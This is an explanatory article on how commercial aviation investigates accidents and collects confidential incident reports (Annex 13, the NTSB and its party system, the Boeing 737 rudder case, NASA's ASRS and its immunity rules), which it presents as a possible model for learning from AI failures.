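# Aviation accident investigation and incident reporting as a model for learning from AI failures

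## How safe flying has become, and the institutions behind it

Aviation accident investigation is the official inquiry into why an aircraft crashed. Incident reporting collects accounts, mostly from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, of errors and close calls that did not end in a crash. Commercial aviation does both on a large scale and tries to keep both separate from punishing individuals. Regulators, airlines and manufacturers use the findings to change equipment, training and procedures. Governments and airlines built much of this system in the same half-century that flying became far safer.

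Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured that change as the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. Worldwide, the chance was 1 in 350,000 in 1968-1977. Over the following decades it fell to 1 in 750,000, then 1 in 1.3 million, 1 in 2.7 million and, for 2008-2017, 1 in 7.9 million. For 2018-2022 it was 1 in 13.7 million, which made passengers about 39 times safer than in the first period, according to MIT's *Study* (2024), a summary of the paper. The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, or roughly by half each decade. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), an insurance broker's reprint of an article on the research, points out that the yearly percentage decline held steady, even though progress might be expected to slow as the easy problems run out.

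The total number of deaths has also fallen, even though far more people now fly. The worst year on record was 1985, when 2,230 passengers and crew died in 41 fatal accidents. *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, by the aviation journalist Learmount, reports 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025. The data company Cirium puts average annual passenger deaths at 680 in the first decade of this century, 304 in 2010-2019 and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

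These world averages combine countries with very different levels of risk. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk in 2018-2022 was about 1 in 80 million boardings. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times that of the safest group, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million. Risk there also about halved, so those countries are improving at about the same pace from a worse starting point.

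### What the statistics count

Annex 13, the part of the international civil aviation convention that sets rules for accident investigation, defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. The event must occur between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time the last one gets off. An incident is any other event that affected safety or could have. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have in slightly different circumstances, such as two airliners passing a few hundred feet apart and landing normally. Near misses far outnumber crashes and make up most of the material in a reporting system.

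Statistical bodies define "accident" slightly differently. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counts an event on a commercial flight if it killed someone or did major structural damage. Damage qualifies if repairs cost more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, or if the aircraft is a total loss. If a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence, that is therefore an accident under Annex 13 but not under IATA's definition. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies and the published rates somewhat understate the improvement in safety.

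Such choices make a surprising difference. The table compares the counts for 2025 from IATA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). The foundation is an independent body that maintains a public database of accidents.

| Count for 2025 | Flights covered | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 | 387 |
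| IATA | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners of all types, including piston-engined ones | 101 | 12 | 420 on board, 33 on the ground |

ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, while IATA counted eight, up from seven. Both organisations found fewer accidents overall but more deaths. IATA's figure for deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, compared with a five-year average of 198.

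Measures of safety also depend on what the count is divided by. Barnett and Reig Torra's risk per boarding is the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried. Barnett considers it the most defensible measure because it gives the risk that a traveller wants to know. In *World Airline Safety*, Barnett (2019) himself illustrated an oddity in it. If a Boeing 737 hits a mountain and nobody survives, the crash is the same evidence about safety whether the aircraft was full or two-thirds empty, yet the full one adds three times as many deaths to the total.

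The number of accidents per flight avoids this problem because every accident counts once, but a scraped tail on take-off then counts as much as a crash that kills everyone on board. The rate of fatal accidents is more informative. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021-2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012-2016.

IATA's "fatality risk" counts each accident as the share of people on board who died, whatever the size of the aircraft. IATA adds up these shares and divides the sum by the number of flights in millions. A crash that kills all 12 people on a small turboprop adds 1 to the sum, while one that kills 60 of the 240 people on a large jet adds 0.25. The fatality risk for 2025 was 0.17 per million flights, which over 38.7 million flights is equivalent to losing between six and seven aircraft with no survivors. For 2024 it was 0.06, equivalent to a little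 over two such aircraft.

The measures can move in opposite directions. In 2025 the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, while the fatality risk nearly tripled. More people died in 2025 than in any of the previous six years, but the fatality risk was higher in 2021, at 0.22, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

IATA's data show only about six fatal accidents a year, so a single crash can greatly change the annual death toll. Two crashes accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths on board in 2025. Air India flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 people on board, and PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with a helicopter over Washington in January, killing all 64 people on the plane. Worldwide air travel deaths rose from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018. Because of such swings, Barnett prefers to compare whole decades, MIT News reported.

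It is hard to tell whether the long decline has continued into the 2020s. IATA's five-year average for fatality risk fell from 0.21 in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was 0.12 again in 2025. The five-year accident rate has stayed around 1.3 per million flights since 2021. Learmount thinks safety has been fairly constant over the last ten years, at around the best level ever reached. Barnett and Reig Torra found no slowdown in the decline, but their data end in 2022. A five-year average is based on about thirty fatal crashes, so the recent lack of improvement could be a plateau or bad luck. Full-year figures for 2026 are not due until 2027. The deadliest crash of 2026 up to early December, which killed 69 people, involved a Colombian Air Force transport, and airline statistics exclude such military flights.

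### The institutions

ICAO is the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on common rules for air transport, including Annex 13. It cannot ground or fine an airline, and its standards take effect only when states write them into national law and enforce them. It also audits how well states oversee safety. The worldwide average score reached 69 percent in 2025, and one of the weakest areas was resolving safety problems that authorities had already identified.

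National regulators hold the powers that ICAO lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States approves manufacturers' aircraft designs, licenses pilots, certifies airlines and can penalise any of them. It also operates the country's air traffic control, so an inquiry into a collision may well have to examine the FAA's own conduct.

That is one reason for having a separate investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States, publishes their "probable cause" and issues safety recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. It cannot make rules or impose penalties, and the FAA may reject its recommendations. Britain and France have comparable bodies. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation, but some countries are much less able to do this than others. IATA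 found completed reports for 63 percent of accidents worldwide between 2019 and 2023, but for only 19 percent of those in Africa.

NASA, the American space agency, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential accounts of things that went wrong. The FAA pays for the system but does not hold the reports. NASA has no authority over anyone's licence, and its staff remove anything that could identify the reporter before sharing a report.

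Airlines train the crews, maintain the aircraft and hold most of the data on how flights go. They also run a safety audit through IATA, which represents more than 370 airlines. Carriers on the audit's registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other carriers. Some of that gap is probably due to the type of aircraft rather than the audit, because unregistered carriers mostly fly turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets worldwide that year.

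Manufacturers know how their aircraft are supposed to work, so investigators need their engineers. When an investigation finds a fault in a design, manufacturers also design the modifications and revise the manuals. Their position is awkward because a company that helps to explain a crash may later have to defend itself in court over it.

Pilots' and controllers' unions send technical experts to investigations. They also defend members who face discipline, so they have a direct interest in the terms on which people report their own mistakes. A reporting scheme that the unions distrust is unlikely to receive many reports.

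### From a crash to a correction

An accident in 1974 shows how these parts connect and what happened when one was missing. On 1 December a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, struck a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The NTSB found that the crew had descended too early after the controller cleared them for the approach. Pilots and controllers had different ideas of what such a clearance meant and who was responsible for keeping the aircraft above the terrain.

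Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for passing the warning to TWA. The FAA later changed the procedure so that a pilot cleared for an approach stays at the last assigned altitude until the aircraft reaches a charted part of the route with its own minimum altitude. In 1976 NASA opened the ASRS, which allowed companies to learn from reports like the United crew's at other companies.

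Stories of this kind, together with the statistics, explain why aviation comes up so often in debates about artificial intelligence. People who want AI companies to report their failures, or want an independent body to investigate them, cite aviation as proof that institutions can learn from failure, because an industry with strong commercial pressures and a dangerous product found a way to make its mistakes public and useful. The statistics are not enough to establish this. Barnett and Reig Torra measured the decline in risk without trying to establish its causes, and engines and navigation improved in the same decades as investigation. Aviation could also lose an aircraft, find out why and carry on flying, while the worst failures of advanced AI might not leave that chance.

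## How crashes are investigated without assigning blame

The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) gives accident investigation a single aim, to prevent further accidents and incidents. It adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." This rule exists because investigators depend on what pilots, mechanics and engineers choose to tell them, and people say less when they expect their words to be used in a lawsuit or prosecution.

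Annex 13 also requires every country to have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator, although ICAO made this a binding standard only in 2016. In the United States, the NTSB opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, but the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed it from the department. The act became law in January 1975, a month after the TWA crash near Dulles raised questions about the FAA's own procedures.

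The country where an aircraft crashes may delegate the investigation to another country. The countries that registered the aircraft, host the airline, designed the aircraft and built it may each send an official representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. For example, India led the investigation of the 2025 Air India crash at Ahmedabad, and the United States could take part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. A country that lost citizens, as Britain did at Ahmedabad, has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the site, see the facts cleared for release and receive the final report.

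### From the first call to the recommendation

An investigation begins when the country where the accident happened notifies the others involved, which it must do as fast as it can, without waiting for missing details. In the United States, NTSB managers then decide whether to send investigators, and a major accident gets a "Go Team" led by an investigator-in-charge. If the crash turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

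The authorities must then preserve the evidence by guarding the wreckage against theft, damage and decay, and photographing anything that might disappear. Rescuers may move wreckage to free people, but otherwise the investigator-in-charge controls it. American investigators can enter the site, copy company records and issue subpoenas. The NTSB alone decides how to test a part and who may watch, which matters because some tests destroy the part.

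Airliners carry two flight recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and heading, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds. Annex 13 requires investigators to read them out without delay, and a country without a suitable laboratory should use another country's. The NTSB's laboratory in Washington handled 529 recording devices in fiscal 2025, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB*. The investigating country sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved within thirty days. ICAO now recommends also publishing a preliminary report within that time if the accident has attracted wide public attention.

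Specialist groups do most of the fact-finding, each covering a subject such as the engines, the aircraft's structure or air traffic control. An NTSB investigator chairs each group, and its other members come from the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and the FAA. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The groups usually report to a joint meeting at the end of each day, where the investigators may decide that a hazard is serious enough for an urgent recommendation.

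Every member of a group must sign its field notes before leaving the site. Members who disagree with part of the notes still sign, and write their objections into them. The chairman later turns the notes into a factual report, which the members check. These reports go into the public docket, a file that anyone can read. The NTSB may also hold a public hearing to question witnesses, sometimes before all the laboratory tests are finished.

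NTSB staff do the analysis themselves. The outside organisations may propose findings in writing, but they must send one another copies. The staff reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report with a probable cause. In major cases, the board's members vote on the draft at a public meeting. The board has five seats, and the president nominates each member for a five-year term, subject to Senate confirmation.

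Under Annex 13, the investigating country sends its draft report to the other countries that took part. They normally have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask for more time. If they dispute a technical point and the investigators do not accept the objection, they can have it attached to the published report. Under Annex 13, the report should also give both the immediate causes and the deeper ones in the organisations involved, for example a pilot's late reaction and the airline's poor training for that situation.

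The investigating country should publish the final report as soon as possible and, "if possible, within twelve months". If the report is late, the country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Even the NTSB, a well-equipped investigator, aims for 12 to 24 months.

Safety recommendations can come at any stage of an investigation. The NTSB regards them as the most important product of its work, and they may address a hazard unrelated to the probable cause. If investigators find blocked emergency exits in an aircraft that crashed because of an engine failure, they can make recommendations about both. A country that receives a recommendation must reply within ninety days with what it has done or is considering, or with its reasons for doing nothing. NTSB staff then keep in touch with recipients and track their progress.

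### What can still reach a court

Annex 13 requires the safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings to assign blame, but both may need the same evidence. ICAO suggests, for instance, that a court official could travel with a flight recorder to the laboratory, so that the court keeps legal custody while the investigators get the data.

Investigators must also keep certain records, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and their own opinions about the evidence, from being used for anything other than investigating accidents. However, each country chooses an authority, which may be a judge, that can release a record if it decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Some countries also prosecute crews after accidents, which Annex 13 does not forbid.

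American law has a firmer rule for civil cases. The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB board report from being used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Lawyers therefore cannot read the board's finding of probable cause to a jury.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), courts may admit the factual reports by investigators and group chairmen. NTSB employees may consult those reports when they testify, but they may not use the board's report. A jury could therefore hear that a valve jammed in a laboratory test, but not that the NTSB thinks the jam caused the crash. The lawyers would have to find their own expert to argue that the jam was the cause.

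Under a separate rule for cockpit recordings, lawyers can normally obtain only the part of the transcript that the NTSB has published. A judge may read the rest in private and release more if a fair trial requires it, according to the law firm Alan Armstrong Law.

These rules protect the board's judgment better than they protect the companies that supply the evidence. Those companies must even promise not to claim legal privilege later over information they received through the investigation. The bar does keep the official conclusion from deciding a lawsuit, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording. They may still do so, since the public and the regulator also read the report.

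### The party system

The outside organisations that join an NTSB investigation are called parties. The law makes the FAA a party to every investigation, and the NTSB chooses the others from organisations whose people, products or activities were involved in the accident. These usually include the airline, the unions, and the makers of the aircraft and its engines.

This arrangement gives the NTSB expertise it would otherwise lack, since it investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and could not employ an expert on every part of every aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the parties also learn about dangerous faults during the investigation, so they can start to correct them before it ends. For example, a manufacturer can warn other airlines once the investigator-in-charge has approved the text of the warning.

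The companies with the most to lose from a finding help to gather the evidence for it. Salon (1999) reported that many people considered this the NTSB's glaring weakness. Defenders replied that every party has a conflict of interest. That reply has some merit, because a pilots' union has good reason to notice if a manufacturer is slanting the evidence against a dead crew. But the parties are a weaker check on each other if they share an interest, or if only the manufacturer understands the part in question.

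Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to study the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. The report recommended strengthening the system rather than replacing it. It also found that the NTSB's shortages of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations. The two problems are related, because an investigator who knows little about an aircraft system is less likely to notice what a company has left out.

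Six years later, the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, described continuing concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and language of findings. Some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities. That would give it a second opinion on the most disputed tests, but an outside laboratory would still need the manufacturer to explain how the part was meant to work.

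As safeguards, the NTSB bars lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants from taking part, and requires the company's representatives to have technical skills that the investigation needs. These representatives work under an NTSB chairman and may not withhold relevant information. They need permission to share information with colleagues outside the investigation, and only the NTSB may discuss the investigation's progress with the press. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks these rules.

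The most important safeguard is probably that the parties take no part in the analysis. Annex 13 is less strict, because it entitles foreign representatives to join meetings about the causes and recommendations. But even under the American rules, the manufacturer's engineers see the evidence as it emerges, while the families of the dead have nobody in the specialist groups and must wait for the NTSB to release it.

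### The Boeing 737 rudder

The investigation of the Boeing 737's rudder tested most of these arrangements. The rudder is a hinged panel on the tail fin that turns the nose left or right, and pilots control it with pedals. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a 737-200, was about to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived almost vertically into a park, killing all 25 people on board.

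The aircraft's data recorder stored only five kinds of measurement, which did not include the rudder's position. After 21 months, the NTSB reported that it could not determine the cause. The two explanations it considered most likely were a fault in the flight controls and a violent, rotating wind coming off the mountains.

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a 737-300, was approaching Pittsburgh when it flew through the wake of a Boeing 727 a few miles ahead. Such wakes usually cause no more than a jolt, but the aircraft kept rolling to the left and hit the ground less than thirty seconds later, killing all 132 people on board. Its recorder was better than United's but still did not store the positions of the rudder or the pedals, so investigators had to infer the rudder's probable movements from the aircraft's heading and other movements.

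The investigators' calculations suggested that the rudder had swung fully to the left, but did not show why. Boeing argued that a startled pilot might have pushed the left pedal and held it down. USAir and the pilots' union blamed a fault in the rudder system. Each explanation suited the party that offered it, and the pilots had died, so they could not say what had happened.

On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, another 737-200, was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, when it suddenly yawed and rolled to the right. The captain pushed hard on the left pedal, which felt stiffer than usual, turned the control wheel to the left, and used uneven engine power to help straighten the aircraft. The crew regained control and landed. All 53 people on board survived, one with minor injuries.

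The captain could tell investigators which pedal he had pressed and how it had felt, whereas in the two crashes they could only infer what the pilots had done with their feet. Investigators could also remove and test parts from the intact aircraft, and neither a mountain wind nor another aircraft's wake could easily explain what it had done.

The flight also helped explain why some crews might survive such a fault. A pilot can use the wheel to counter the roll from a fully deflected rudder only above a certain speed. Eastwind was flying at about 250 knots, well above that speed, while USAir was at about 190 knots, very close to it.

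Investigators still had to explain how a rudder could move the wrong way. A hydraulic valve with one metal slide inside another controlled the rudder. In tests that began in August 1996, investigators chilled the unit from the USAir aircraft and then pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the outer slide jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the results realised that the inner slide could then travel too far and send fluid in the wrong direction. A pilot who pressed the left pedal would get right rudder, and pressing harder would not help.

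This showed both the value and the awkwardness of the party system. The engineer who spotted the reversal worked for the company with the most to lose from the discovery, and that company continued to dispute that a reversal had caused the USAir crash.

The evidence was never conclusive. Investigators found no marks of a jam in the valves from the three aircraft, although their tests suggested that a jam could occur without leaving any. The temperature change in the test was more extreme than they expected in normal flight. The NTSB relied on how well a rudder reversal fitted the recorded movements of all three aircraft, the Eastwind captain's account, and the behaviour of the valve. In March 1999 it concluded that the USAir aircraft's rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. In 2001 it revised its report on United 585 to give the same explanation. Annex 13 requires investigators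 to reopen a case if significant new evidence appears, and here the evidence came from other flights.

Before the investigation ended, the FAA ordered a new emergency procedure for pilots and a redesigned valve. The NTSB wanted further changes because a single valve could still be a weak point. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to fit a new rudder control system with better backup by November 2008, more than 17 years after the crash at Colorado Springs. The FAA also required flight recorders to store many more measurements, including the rudder data that investigators had lacked.

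ICAO notes that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result", and Annex 13 requires countries to investigate serious incidents involving all but small aircraft. The Eastwind incident shows why these investigations are worth the effort, although it also helped that investigators were already looking for a rudder fault when it happened. Pilots had complained about the rudder on the same aircraft in the preceding weeks, and their complaints had gone to the airline's mechanics.

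### Where the process breaks down

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, so an investigation can correctly identify what went wrong and still change nothing. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted somewhat more than 80 percent of its recommendations over its history. That figure covers all forms of transport, and it does not reflect how long each change took or whether the rejected recommendations were the ones that would have saved the most lives. Sometimes the board has to turn to legislators. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board was still pressing Congress for a safety bill after the 2025 Washington collision.

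In many countries, investigations do not produce a usable report. IATA found a worldwide completion rate of 63 percent for 2019-2023, but the rate varied widely by region. It was highest in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, at 81 percent, followed by North America at 78 percent and Europe at 75 percent. The rate was 68 percent in Asia-Pacific, 67 percent in both North Asia and the Middle East and North Africa, 60 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and only 19 percent in Africa.

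African airlines also had more than seven times the world's average accident rate in 2021-2025. The region produces the fewest complete accounts of its accidents, although it has the most to learn from them. Airlines elsewhere miss useful lessons too, because they fly many of the same types of aircraft. Completed reports may also be hard to find or lack clear recommendations, and IATA has set up a central collection of recommendations to make them easier to use.

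If a country neither investigates an accident nor delegates the work, Annex 13 offers only a weak remedy. Another country with a right to take part may ask to investigate, and if it gets no answer within thirty days, it should go ahead with whatever information it has. This does not give it a right to visit the site or examine the wreckage, so it may have little evidence to work with.

The NTSB has a different weakness, because its independence depends partly on the president, who appoints its members. The White House removed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another, Todd Inman, in March 2026. John DeLeeuw, a former airline safety executive, joined the board that same month. Vice Chairman Michael Graham then announced that he would retire on 2 October 2026, little more than three months after the Senate had confirmed him for another term. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham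 Retiring*, reported that this would leave three members unless someone filled a seat first.

The board needs at least three members to carry out its duties, so if it had only three, one more departure would stop it from voting on a probable cause, though staff investigators could still collect evidence. The removals also matter because the board has to judge the FAA, whose head is also appointed by the president. No evidence has emerged that the removals changed the finding in any investigation, but members who fear dismissal may find it harder to criticise the government.

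## How confidential incident reporting works

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew reported a mistake that had nearly caused a crash, using a programme that the airline had started that January. Pilots could report problems anonymously, and the airline promised not to punish them for what they reported. The captain had taken the approach clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The crew reached that altitude about 25 nautical miles out and realised the mistake only after landing. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same descent and hit a ridge at about 1,670 feet.

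The approach chart made the mistake easier. Its map showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch of the route, but its side view covered only the last six miles, where the minimum was 1,800 feet. TWA's captain noticed the higher figure but decided that the controller's clearance overrode it, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

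United took its crew's report seriously and contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles. Its representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport, but TWA's crew received it at 44 miles. United also showed the chart to several of its own pilots. They all read it correctly, so the company saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA and only warned its own crews to check the minimum altitudes before descending.

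TWA and the US Air Force had each told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". Organisations were not sharing the evidence they held, a problem that a national reporting system could fix. But the NTSB found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years without resolving it, and more reports would not necessarily have changed that. Witnesses told the board that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that would give immunity to people who reported them.

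### Why the reports went to NASA

The FAA opened its own programme in spring 1975. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would discipline nobody involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But reports went to an office at FAA headquarters, and the FAA asked reporters for a name and signature on the form attached to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975). Reporters who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law".

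The programme had received no reports after six months, according to Linda Connell, a later director of the ASRS, in *Safety through confidentiality*, from the aircraft owners and pilots association AOPA. It may have received a few, since *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over.

Pilots had reason to distrust the FAA. From 1968 to 1971 it had run a programme for reporting near collisions, which at first promised immunity. The FAA withdrew that promise after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the programme. Many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, therefore told the FAA that it could have a reporting system only if somebody else received the reports, and suggested NASA.

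NASA had no power over anyone's licence, and researchers at its Ames Research Center were already studying human error in aviation. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Charles Billings, one of its founders.

The FAA's offer of immunity was almost the same in both years, so immunity alone cannot explain the difference. The change in who received the reports probably mattered most, but pilots' and controllers' organisations also began urging their members to take part after NASA and the FAA agreed to leave airline names and aircraft models out of the database. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard drew a similar lesson from directing the system. He thought a reporting system might succeed without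 waiving penalties, but not without a promise that reports would never be used as evidence against the people who filed them.

### One report's path through the system

*Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, by Cheaney and Billings, reprinted a typical report from the early years. A copilot wrote that the captain had begun a descent in good time but then descended too slowly. The copilot once or twice mentioned the altitude they had to meet, but did not insist. They passed the required point several thousand feet too high, and the controller told them they had lost the required separation from another aircraft. The copilot had got up at 2.30 for the 5 a.m. departure and thought neither pilot had been as sharp as usual.

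Today that copilot could file the report online or by prepaid post. The form has an identification strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. It leaves the reporter's name on both.

For any other report, an analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so NASA can no longer look up who wrote the report. The strip is the reporter's only proof of filing.

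The analysts next combine reports from different people about the same event. They remove names, companies and any other details that could identify someone, and often replace the airport with the invented code ZZZ. Spotting such details takes some knowledge of aviation, because an unusual route or aircraft can identify a crew even without names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

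Analysts then label each event in the story so that researchers can find similar cases. The copilot's report received labels for work scheduling, fatigue, an altitude restriction and poor monitoring in the cockpit, among others. At the time, the database had 17 reports labeled for fatigue and 149 for altitude restrictions. Reynard explained that analysts also record what stopped the event from becoming an accident. They do not investigate whether the reporter's account is true, and the system's rules forbid them from checking it with other people.

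If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it. For example, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. NASA does not tell the recipient what to do, and the recipient may do nothing. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies, 70 of which reported that somebody was taking action. Two decades later, an evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the alert process needed improvement (Corrie, 1997, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

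Most reports never lead to an alert. The analysts select some for a public database. When AOPA interviewed Connell in 2018, the database held about 7 percent of all reports received. NASA also reprints extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which lets pilots learn from other people's mistakes and shows those who file reports that somebody reads them.

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846, and NASA issued 36 alerts.

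Over its fifty years, the system has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. Many reports may now describe hazards that NASA already knows about. Analysts may also have less time for each report, because the system's funding stayed flat from 1997 until at least 2018 while reports multiplied. When the federal government asked for comments on the system in 2025, some pilots feared cuts, but officials described the review as routine, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

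### What the immunity covers

Reporters have two separate protections, one of which covers the report itself. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and criminal offences, according to the online copy of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

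The FAA may still learn about the violation in another way, for instance from a controller who saw it on radar. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. Under Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA will nevertheless impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
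- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of federal aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The person proves that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude by mistake and files a report the next day. If the FAA opens a case, the pilot can show the stamped strip as proof of filing, have the suspension waived and keep flying. The finding of a violation stays on record, and the pilot cannot use the waiver again for a violation in the following five years. The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers who are covered by a separate programme.

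These terms are narrower than the original ones. In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified.

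Pilots, controllers and their allies in Congress disputed nearly all of this. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. NASA's staff checked about 3,300 of the FAA's 1978 enquiries and found a matching report for only 175.

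Bond's opponents showed that he had exaggerated the damage, but they did not show that there was none. The original waiver had protected everyone involved in an incident once any of them reported it, so a careless pilot could escape punishment because a colleague had reported the incident.

The compromise took effect in July 1979. It protected only the person who filed a report, required that person to prove they had filed it, and withheld the waiver from anyone with an earlier violation. In return, the FAA put into regulation its promise not to use the reports. Reynard believed that the broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme. Reports rose from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 32,000 a year by 1997, despite some fears that people would stop filing them. Nobody knows how many more the old terms would have attracted.

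### Company programmes and flight data

Airlines later added their own reporting programmes. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their company, and a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews the reports. This involves the regulator again, but under an agreement that the union has signed. In 2018 Congress made it easier to have a report accepted by creating a presumption that a voluntary safety report qualifies for the programme, according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. A company may share such a report internally before the committee has reviewed it, but must attach a disclaimer.

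An airline's own reporting programme can collect details about its routes, training and equipment that people might not send to a national system, and the airline can act on them directly. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, warns that fear of lawsuits can distort what employees write, and that a company may suppress findings that make it look bad. A warning can also stay inside one company, as it did at United in 1974, but most airlines with an ASAP reduce this risk by sharing reports with NASA.

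All these programmes depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it, whereas Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. Airlines in the programme routinely collect this data, and computers search it for signs of trouble. They can find approaches that were slightly too fast or too steep, even if the crew landed normally and thought no more about it. One such approach is hardly worth a report, but hundreds at the same runway may reveal a badly designed procedure.

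Recorders also provide a check on people's impressions. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. Because recorders run on uneventful flights too, an airline can use them to calculate how often an event happens per thousand landings, which it cannot do from voluntary reports.

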